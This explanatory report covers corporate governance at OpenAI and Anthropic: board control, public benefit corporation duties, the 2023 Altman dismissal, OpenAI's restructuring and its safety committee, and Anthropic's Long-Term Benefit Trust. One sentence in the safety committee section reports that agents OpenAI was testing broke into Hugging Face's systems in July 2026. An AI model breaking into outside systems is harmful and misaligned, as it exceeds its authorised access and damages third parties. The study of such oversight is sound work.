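# Governance structures and decision-making transparency at frontier AI developers

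## What does it mean to govern a company, and what is different about frontier AI?

Corporate governance is the rules and customs that determine who directs a company, who can replace those people, and whom they answer to. Frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time, have drawn unusual attention to the subject because some of them have arranged control in ways that few other companies have tried. A nonprofit appoints the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. Anthropic's founders hold a bare majority of the votes on most other matters.

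### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders own a corporation but do not run it. They elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, oversees that person's work and can dismiss them, and the chief executive and other executives hire the staff and run the business. OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations, and the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter sets the outline. The board manages the company or directs those who do, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director, usually without giving a reason. (Where directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need a cause unless the company's charter provides otherwise.)

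Electing directors therefore gives only indirect control over who is chief executive. A majority shareholder who wants a new chief executive must persuade the directors or replace them. Similarly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, Anthropic's trust can elect and remove directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers and employees tell them. No board could work without this reliance, but it means that a board's view of how dangerous a new model might be comes largely from the people it supervises.

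Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve, normally the corporation and its shareholders. Shareholders can sue directors who breach it. In an essay introducing its trust, Anthropic points out that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares. Each of these pushes a board towards the shareholders' financial interests.

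How hard they push is disputed. The legal scholar Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that even on a strict reading of Delaware law, directors may put safety first if they can plausibly connect it to the company's long-term value, and that courts rarely second-guess them. An ordinary board has much less freedom to refuse a very high offer for the whole company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, he said, Musk's offer so far exceeded their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty.

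### Share classes, control and the charter

A company can give some shares more votes than others. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, a corporation may issue several classes of shares, each with full, limited or no voting powers. The terms must appear in its certificate of incorporation (the charter, its founding document) or in a board resolution that the charter permits. If a company has 100 ordinary shares with one vote each and ten founders' shares with twenty votes each, the founders own about 9% of the shares but cast two thirds of the votes.

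Young technology companies use this freedom heavily. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms usually invest in exchange for board seats and preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack. The investors often end up with most of the voting power, but in other startups the founders keep it or the two groups share it.

A charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, even if that class has no right to profits, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's trust depends on this provision. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a class that elects a majority of the board but has no economic rights, and an ordinary class for public investors with one vote per share.

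Stock exchanges apply different rules to a company when one holder has enough votes to control it. Nasdaq (2009) defines a controlled company as one in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors. Such a company is exempt from most of the exchange's rules on independent directors. It needs neither a majority-independent board nor an independent compensation committee, according to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, a law firm's guide to the listing rules. The exemption applies regardless of who the controlling holder is or why it has control. Anthropic qualifies because of its trust's power over the board, and Reuters reported, in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), that the company uses the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles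 board nominations. Anthropic designed this arrangement to distance the board from investors, but it also relaxes a rule meant to keep boards independent of management.

None of these terms is permanent. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter sets out how a company changes its charter. The board adopts a resolution that proposes the amendment and declares it advisable. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must then approve it. If the amendment would harm the powers or special rights of one class, a majority of that class must also approve it, even if the charter gives the class no vote. A charter may require a larger majority for some decisions, and removing that requirement takes the same larger majority. Shareholders cannot start an amendment without the board, so whoever elects most of the directors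 has strong influence over whether one reaches a vote. To judge how durable an unusual structure is, a reader needs to examine the passage on amendments as closely as the passage that grants the powers.

### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, or PBCs. Like other for-profit companies, a PBC has shareholders, directors and executives, but its directors have a different task. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and one or more specific public benefits named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

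The duty to balance the three interests is looser than it may sound. The statute does not rank them, and a director meets the duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to a particular member of the public on account of that person's interest in the stated benefit. Unless the charter provides otherwise, the rules on directors' personal liability do not treat a failure to strike the balance as bad faith or disloyalty if the director has no conflict of interest. The law therefore gives a board good protection if it wants to be cautious and nearly as much if it does not.

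Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, the plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a company listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares with a market value of at least $2 million, whichever is less. Reuters gave Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion, 2% of which is $30 billion. Few shareholders could reach that threshold, and those who could would probably not want to endanger their investment with a lawsuit. Once Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, $2 million was enough. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders need 2%.

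A lower threshold does not make such a case easy to win. In a lay guide to the governance of both companies, jeanne-s (2026) cites legal commentary that had found no reported case of a shareholder successfully suing to protect a public benefit mission. The restriction covers only the balancing duty, so anyone with a claim can still bring other lawsuits, such as those over copyright.

A PBC must give its shareholders a statement at least once every two years. Its charter or bylaws can require it to report annually or to publish the statement, but the law does not. The statement must contain the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of those affected, the board's standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The board therefore both sets the standards and assesses the company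 against them, and no outsider has to check the statement unless the charter or bylaws call for a third-party standard or certification. Anthropic goes further than the law requires. In the foreword to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei promises a public report every year, though a promise in a foreword is easier to drop than a requirement in a charter.

The outside experts whom the Associated Press interviewed before Anthropic's listing similarly complained that public benefit corporations (PBCs) in general have wide leeway in deciding how to measure their benefit to society, and that benefit is harder to measure than profit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expected the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Existing listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade,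 are far smaller and offer little guidance.

### The case for special governance, and the case against

Anthropic has made the fullest argument for going beyond the PBC form, and it has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The argument rests on externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who never agreed to the transaction that caused them, as when a factory pollutes a river. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly and can bargain over price and terms, but the general public can't. The larger the effects on people outside the bargain, the less reason there is to expect a board answerable only to shareholders to look after them. In most hazardous industries, the law partly protects these people. Anthropic claims that AI may produce unprecedented externalities, from national security risks to threats to humanity as a whole, and that the technology is moving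 faster than the laws and social norms that restrain other dangerous businesses.

On this view, public benefit corporation status is only a partial solution, because it lets directors weigh the public interest but leaves investors with the power to elect, remove and sue them. Directors would have a reason to use their freedom only if someone other than the investors held some of that power. Anthropic intends its trust for rare decisions with very high stakes, such as whether to evaluate a model carefully for catastrophic risks when a rival is about to get to market first. It does not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, where it sees little conflict between profit and mission.

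Weiss doubts that such arrangements work. He calls the disinterested outsiders "alignment stewards" and sees two weaknesses in their position. First, they may hold the votes while others control the money, computing power and expertise the company needs to survive, and stewards may well give way if the alternative is to let the company fail. Second, they may be worse at the job. Unsafe conduct can come from a conflict of interest, where managers see the danger but prefer the profit, or from incompetence, where nobody sees the danger in time. Replacing insiders with outsiders helps with the conflict of interest but may worsen the incompetence, since outsiders know less about the product. Weiss adds that unusual structures may deter investors and skilled staff. Anthropic's expected valuation seems to count against that last claim, though one extremely successful company is weak evidence about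 others.

Another objection concerns accountability. Overseers who do not answer to investors must answer to someone else, or they become a risk themselves. They may be wrong about what benefits humanity, or come to share the outlook of the company they oversee. Kreps spoke of "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people sincerely believe that their work serves humanity. In the design that Anthropic published, the trustees elect their own successors. The public has no vote on them, even though the reason for having trustees was that the public lacked a voice. Large supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, but this check gives investors final authority.

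The externality argument seems sound. It shows that companies are ordinarily accountable to the wrong people, or at least to too few people. It does not show that any particular substitute works better, and Weiss objects mostly to the substitutes. Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee, rather than leaving the choice to the companies. That would deal with the lag in the law, but the directors on the committee would still depend on executives for information and need the courage to act on it.

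### The decisions at stake, and two distinctions

The governance of frontier AI developers matters mainly because of a few decisions. A developer decides whether to train a more capable model, and whether its own staff may use the model before anyone outside has access. It decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. When something looks wrong, it decides whether to pause, and whether to tell the authorities or the public about the incident. It can also change its safety framework, the published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous, which safeguards they require and who decides. Delaware corporate law does not require a shareholder vote on any of these decisions. They fall under the board's general power to manage the company, and the board may delegate them to a committee or to the executives.

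To judge who really makes a company's decisions, it helps to separate formal power, which is what the governing documents allow a body to do, from practical power, which is what it could do if executives, staff, investors or partners resisted. In November 2023, as Fan and Nguyen recount, OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly 670 of some 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was reinstated and all but one of the old directors had lost their seats.

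There is a similar gap between disclosing structure, which means publishing who holds which powers, and disclosing decisions, which means publishing how those people used their powers in a particular case. Anthropic has told investors which class of shares elects which directors, but jeanne-s could find no public information on whether the trust had taken any part in the company's dispute with the US Department of War in early 2026.

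## How is OpenAI governed?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit charity, appoints all the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. It owns only about a quarter of the company but controls it through a special class of shares. In early December 2026, all nine members of the company's board also sat on the Foundation's board. The Foundation can therefore overrule the company only if several of those nine people reverse decisions they made as company directors.

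### From charity to capped profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, including by developing and distributing it safely, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Building such systems is expensive, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could accept investment and give employees a financial interest.

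The subsidiary had a profit cap. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary, and investors did not elect any of its members. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no seat on the board.

Meanwhile the nonprofit itself did less. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and that in 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautioned that tax forms are a poor guide to whether OpenAI was serving its mission, since its products might serve it. Even so, by 2023 the nonprofit was largely a board with few resources of its own and authority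 over a fast-growing company.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November Sutskever and the three outside members voted to dismiss Altman.

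The board told Altman on a video call that he was fired, removed Brockman as chair and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same evening. In its announcement, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples then or when staff asked for them over the following days.

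Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they replaced Murati, who also wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group and would find jobs for colleagues who followed them. Many employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft's offer made that threat credible. Sutskever also signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

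Late on 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, the economist Larry Summers joined, and D'Angelo stayed on. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

### Why a valid power failed

Nobody seriously disputes that the directors were entitled to dismiss Altman, which took only four votes. But to run OpenAI without him, they needed the cooperation of Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, whom they did not control. Microsoft supplied the computing power and held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued much of the work by hiring OpenAI's staff. Employees had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Many employees also trusted Altman, and the board had not given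 them a reason to stop trusting him.

Toner defended the decision in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, she said, and Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund. She also said he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said the board had kept its plan to dismiss Altman secret because he would have done everything he could to undermine the directors if he had suspected it. In *The Economist* the same month, she and McCauley wrote that they had joined the board hoping that a company could govern itself in the public interest, but now thought that self-governance would not reliably survive the pressure to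 make a profit.

The case against the board rests mainly on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose findings OpenAI summarised in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without notifying important partners in advance, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.

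Neither account is disinterested. Toner was defending her own decision. WilmerHale reported to directors who owed their seats to the settlement that reinstated Altman, and OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's report. Still, the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a board loses trust in a chief executive because he misleads it about safety processes, a lawyer could fairly describe that as a breakdown of trust.

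The two explanations for the board's failure suggest different remedies. If the directors failed because they were badly prepared, a better board with the same powers might succeed. If they failed because Microsoft and the staff could rebuild the company elsewhere, better preparation would not have been enough. Preparation would surely have helped, since the board asked hundreds of people to accept a drastic decision on trust. But Microsoft's offer did not depend on whether the board was right about Altman, and it would probably have been open to his supporters however well the board explained its decision.

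### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI next tried to restructure. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state where OpenAI has its headquarters. Both officials could therefore negotiate with OpenAI on behalf of the public, which had no vote on the plan.

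Under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. That month OpenAI (2025) also wrote to Bonta, rebutting a petition from opponents of the restructuring and insisting that it was meeting its legal obligations. The parties reached a settlement in late October. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detailed terms, and Jennings secured largely the same commitments in return for not objecting to the restructuring.

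The restructuring turned the for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and abolished the profit cap. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a tax filing, obtained by the New York Times, that values the Foundation's holding at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million.

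OpenAI presents this stake as a way to tie the Foundation's resources to the company's success. The stake also gives the Foundation, which oversees the company, a financial reason to want it to grow quickly. A delay that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would, on paper, cost the Foundation more than $10 billion in future grants. The trustees who oversee Anthropic have no comparable interest in that company's share price.

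#### Control through Class N shares

The Foundation's power over the board comes from its Class N shares. While it holds them, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The memorandum describes the power to appoint as "sole" but not the power to remove, so other shareholders might also be able to remove a director, though only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

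Selling new shares to investors dilutes the Foundation's 26% stake without weakening this power. The Foundation's board could still give up the power, because it alone decides whether to relinquish the Class N shares.

As long as it keeps them, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the part of its charter that states the mission
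- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that carry a vote for directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

These vetoes protect the structure but do not cover decisions to train a model, sign a military contract, raise money by issuing shares that carry no vote for directors, or keep or dismiss the chief executive. The Foundation has to act on those matters through the directors it appoints or, where safety is concerned, through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In 2023 the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman directly, but now the company's board would have to do it. If that board refused, the Foundation would first have to replace the board's members.

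#### The rule on safety and security

The company's charter lifts a public benefit corporation's usual balancing duty on safety and security issues. On these issues, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The same rule covers decisions of the SSC. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed the restructuring, considered this the most important concession. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

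The rule is stronger than anything in ordinary corporate law, but it restricts directors' reasons more than their decisions. The mission is that AGI should benefit humanity, so a director who sincerely believes that OpenAI is more careful than its rivals could vote for a quick release on the grounds that falling behind them would harm humanity. A director motivated by profit could make the same argument, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell the two apart. The scope of the rule is also uncertain. In a later review of how OpenAI was keeping its promises, Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that the company had never publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue.

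### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of its four original members (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024 the board gave the committee authority to oversee safety and security in model development and deployment. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

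The 2025 agreements kept the committee in the Foundation rather than the company. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets the company's published criteria for release. Executives therefore cannot overcome an objection by showing that they followed their safety framework. Kolter may not serve as a director of the company, but he may attend all meetings of its board and committees and receives the information its directors get. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had met no resistance.

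The committee's power to delay a release may prove easier to use than the power to remove the chief executive, which the board tried in 2023. A delay leaves the chief executive in office and gives employees little reason to resign. The committee can also apply milder pressure, for example by asking for more data before it finishes a review.

The SSC's powers are clearest when OpenAI releases a model, but danger can arise earlier. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The SSC's general authority covers model development, so it could presumably have demanded changes to the tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warning signs.

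The company must also give the SSC an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security, under a contract with the Foundation. California's attorney general receives a copy, but OpenAI has not published the contract. Outsiders therefore can't see which actions need approval, what happens if the company goes ahead without it, or how the two sides would settle a dispute. The contract's strength also depends on someone being willing to enforce it, as the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's discovered in its long conflict with its parent company.

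The committee could have plenty of help, because the company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation was never meant to carry out, so he may have chosen his words loosely, but it is still an odd description of a body that can halt a release. Without their own staff, part-time directors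 have to rely on the company for almost everything they know about a model.

### What the attorneys general can do

Under the memorandum, the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine such a transaction. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet with the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The Foundation must also give the office advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

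The attorney general's right to notice is weaker than a right of approval. If he objected to a transaction, he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court, and 21 days is a short time to prepare a case about one of the world's most valuable companies. However, he keeps his ordinary powers over charities, the San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement alone. His decision not to object also depended on OpenAI giving him accurate and complete information.

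The agreement binds only OpenAI and the attorney general, so members of the public who think OpenAI has broken it have to convince the attorney general, an elected official, to act. Musk instead sued OpenAI himself, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. He lost because he had sued too late, so the ruling did not settle whether OpenAI was faithful to its mission. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that his lawyer plans to appeal.

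### Two boards with nearly the same members

All these powers belong to the Foundation's board or one of its committees. In mid-2026 the board had eight directors: Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Kolter, the physician and former Gates Foundation chief executive Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter were also directors of the company.

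In July the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the American bank BNY, would join both boards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* linked the appointments to OpenAI's plans for a stock market listing and, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Vince would chair the audit committee.

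In September, the OpenAI Foundation made Paul Christiano a director of the Foundation, a member of the SSC and a non-voting observer on the company's board. Until 2021, he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. Christiano (2026) said in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

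These appointments bring the Foundation's board to eleven members and the company's to nine. Kolter and Christiano are the only Foundation directors who don't also sit on the company's board, so any other member of the SSC is also a director of the company whose releases the committee reviews.

If directors who sit on both boards vote the same way on each, the Foundation can overrule a five-to-four majority on the company's board, but not a six-to-three majority. Objectors to a dangerous decision need five of nine votes to win on the company's board and six of eleven on the Foundation's. If Kolter and Christiano side with them, they need only four dual directors to win on the Foundation's board. Before Christiano joined, Kolter's single vote was too few to turn a losing minority on the company's board into a majority on the Foundation's.

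OpenAI says it keeps the boards together to avoid fragmented governance. This is a reasonable concern, since directors who attend the company's meetings learn things that a separate charity board might miss, and a single board had governed the whole organisation until 2025. But that year the company acquired ordinary shareholders, who own about three quarters of it. A director who owes loyalty to the mission and the public at the Foundation must now also weigh shareholders' financial interests at the company, except on safety and security. To manage this conflict, the memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

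Half the board worked for OpenAI in 2023, but Altman is now the only employee among the eleven directors, so by that measure the board is more independent. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the board decide who counts as independent. *Not For Private Gain* argued that most directors had business ties that could affect their judgement, and noted that OpenAI's website features the banks run by Vélez and Vince as customers. Running a company that buys from OpenAI is a much weaker tie than working for OpenAI, and a large bank can easily change suppliers. These ties matter more if the board rarely hears from anyone without them. CalMatters asked OpenAI what safeguards would protect the Foundation's independence, but the company did not respond (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

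The attorneys general of Delaware and California both required a second director to serve on the Foundation's board but not the company's within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition, which requires two such directors. California's condition refers to "at least one current" Foundation director in addition to Kolter. Read strictly, this could mean that someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025 had to leave the company's board. If so, Christiano, as a newcomer, would not satisfy it, though he serves its purpose at least as well as a long-standing director who gave up a seat on the company's board.

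### The missing word "safely"

OpenAI has also changed how it describes its mission to the tax authorities. In its return for 2023, the nonprofit said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, it dropped the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

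Critics took this as a sign that OpenAI's priorities had changed, and they may be right. Its legal effect is small because the memorandum ties the company to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, regardless of the wording in a tax return, and the company's own charter contains the rule on safety and security. OpenAI must also keep publishing the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain found that this promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but found little public indication of how the company would carry it out.

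### The planned listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. It said then that it had not settled on a date and that some of its plans would be easier to pursue as a private company. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* reports that Altman gave staff a more specific reason for waiting. He said that progress on AI that improves itself might change the world in surprising ways, and that there could be good reasons to be private during that time. He added that the need to pay for computing power might be a reason to go public.

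The date has since moved back. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November Brockman said OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The most recent report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), puts the listing in the first half of that year. It adds that weak investor demand led OpenAI to cut its current fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, so these figures are less certain than the filing.

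The Foundation could keep control of OpenAI after a listing. The company cannot remove the Class N rights without the Foundation's approval, and California would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation approved. If the rights survive, OpenAI would appear to qualify as a controlled company, with the same exemptions as Anthropic. The memorandum would still require a majority of the board, and every member of the audit, compensation and nominating committees, to be independent, so OpenAI could not put an executive on its nominating committee as Anthropic has done.

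## How is Anthropic governed?

Two groups share control of Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. Seven of the company's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on almost all other shareholder decisions, including the election of the remaining directors. If the two groups disagreed, the outcome would probably depend on a single board seat, which the Trust cannot fill without the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control.

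### The Trust's design in 2023

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, at the close of its Series C funding round. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, is the fullest early account. All three helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they knew its documents well but had little reason to dwell on its weaknesses.

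The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and finally three, a majority. Each increase came after a set time or once the company had raised a certain amount of money. Its Class T stock also entitled the trustees to advance notice of some board actions that might materially affect the business.

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, a form allowed by Delaware law in which trustees pursue a goal rather than serve particular people. Its trustees must see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with a commitment to the people its conduct affects. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can take the trustees to court. Because this one does not, the Trust Agreement allows the trustees' duty to be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the general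 public.

Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees now choose their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms so that the others regularly reconsider whether to keep them. That protects the Trust against complacent members, though it would also let trustees quietly drop a colleague who had annoyed the company. Trustees may ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

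The Trust used its main power in May 2025, when it put Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings on the board (Advanced Television, *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). He is now the lead independent director. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had become a trustee. It has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

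The blogger thezvi, who published a close reading of Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may suit its main task of choosing directors. But trustees who suspected that the board was wrong about a dangerous model would have to judge a technical question, largely on information from the company. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was better placed than most to do that, left the Trust in April 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

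### The argument that the Trust was powerless

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the safety practices of AI developers, argued that the Trust might be powerless. Anthropic and its lawyers had acknowledged that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers described this as a failsafe and said that the required supermajority would grow over time, but they did not say how large it was. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to reach it easily. If so, the trustees could lose their powers as soon as they did something those investors disliked, and the threat alone might keep them from doing it.

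He also objected that Anthropic had not published the Trust Agreement or said whether the Trust had elected anyone to the board. He reasoned that publishing a few percentages would have had little downside for the company, so it was probably withholding them because they looked bad. He did not claim that the trustees should answer to nobody. He suggested that an auditor could read the agreement and publish an opinion of it.

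The inference from Anthropic's silence is the weakest part of this argument, since companies often keep contracts private out of habit or on legal advice. His main point does not depend on it. Anthropic cited the Trust as a reason to believe the company would not put profit before safety, but outsiders could not check whether the trustees could act against investors' wishes.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The investors wanted to know that a small group of people with no money at stake could not wreck the company. A stockholder override would reassure them, but it gives everyone else less reason to rely on the trustees.

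*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a follow-up to the critique, examined the company's charter and was more favourable to the Trust. On this reading, the Class T stock would last until the Trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not disempower the Trust in the meantime. The writer admitted that this conclusion "seems crazy". The charter also required Anthropic to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock with half or more of the voting power. By comparison, OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before a change of control.

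Stein-Perlman also became less worried about the stockholders' right to enforce the Trust Agreement. Someone independent told him that such a right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules, though he had not verified this.

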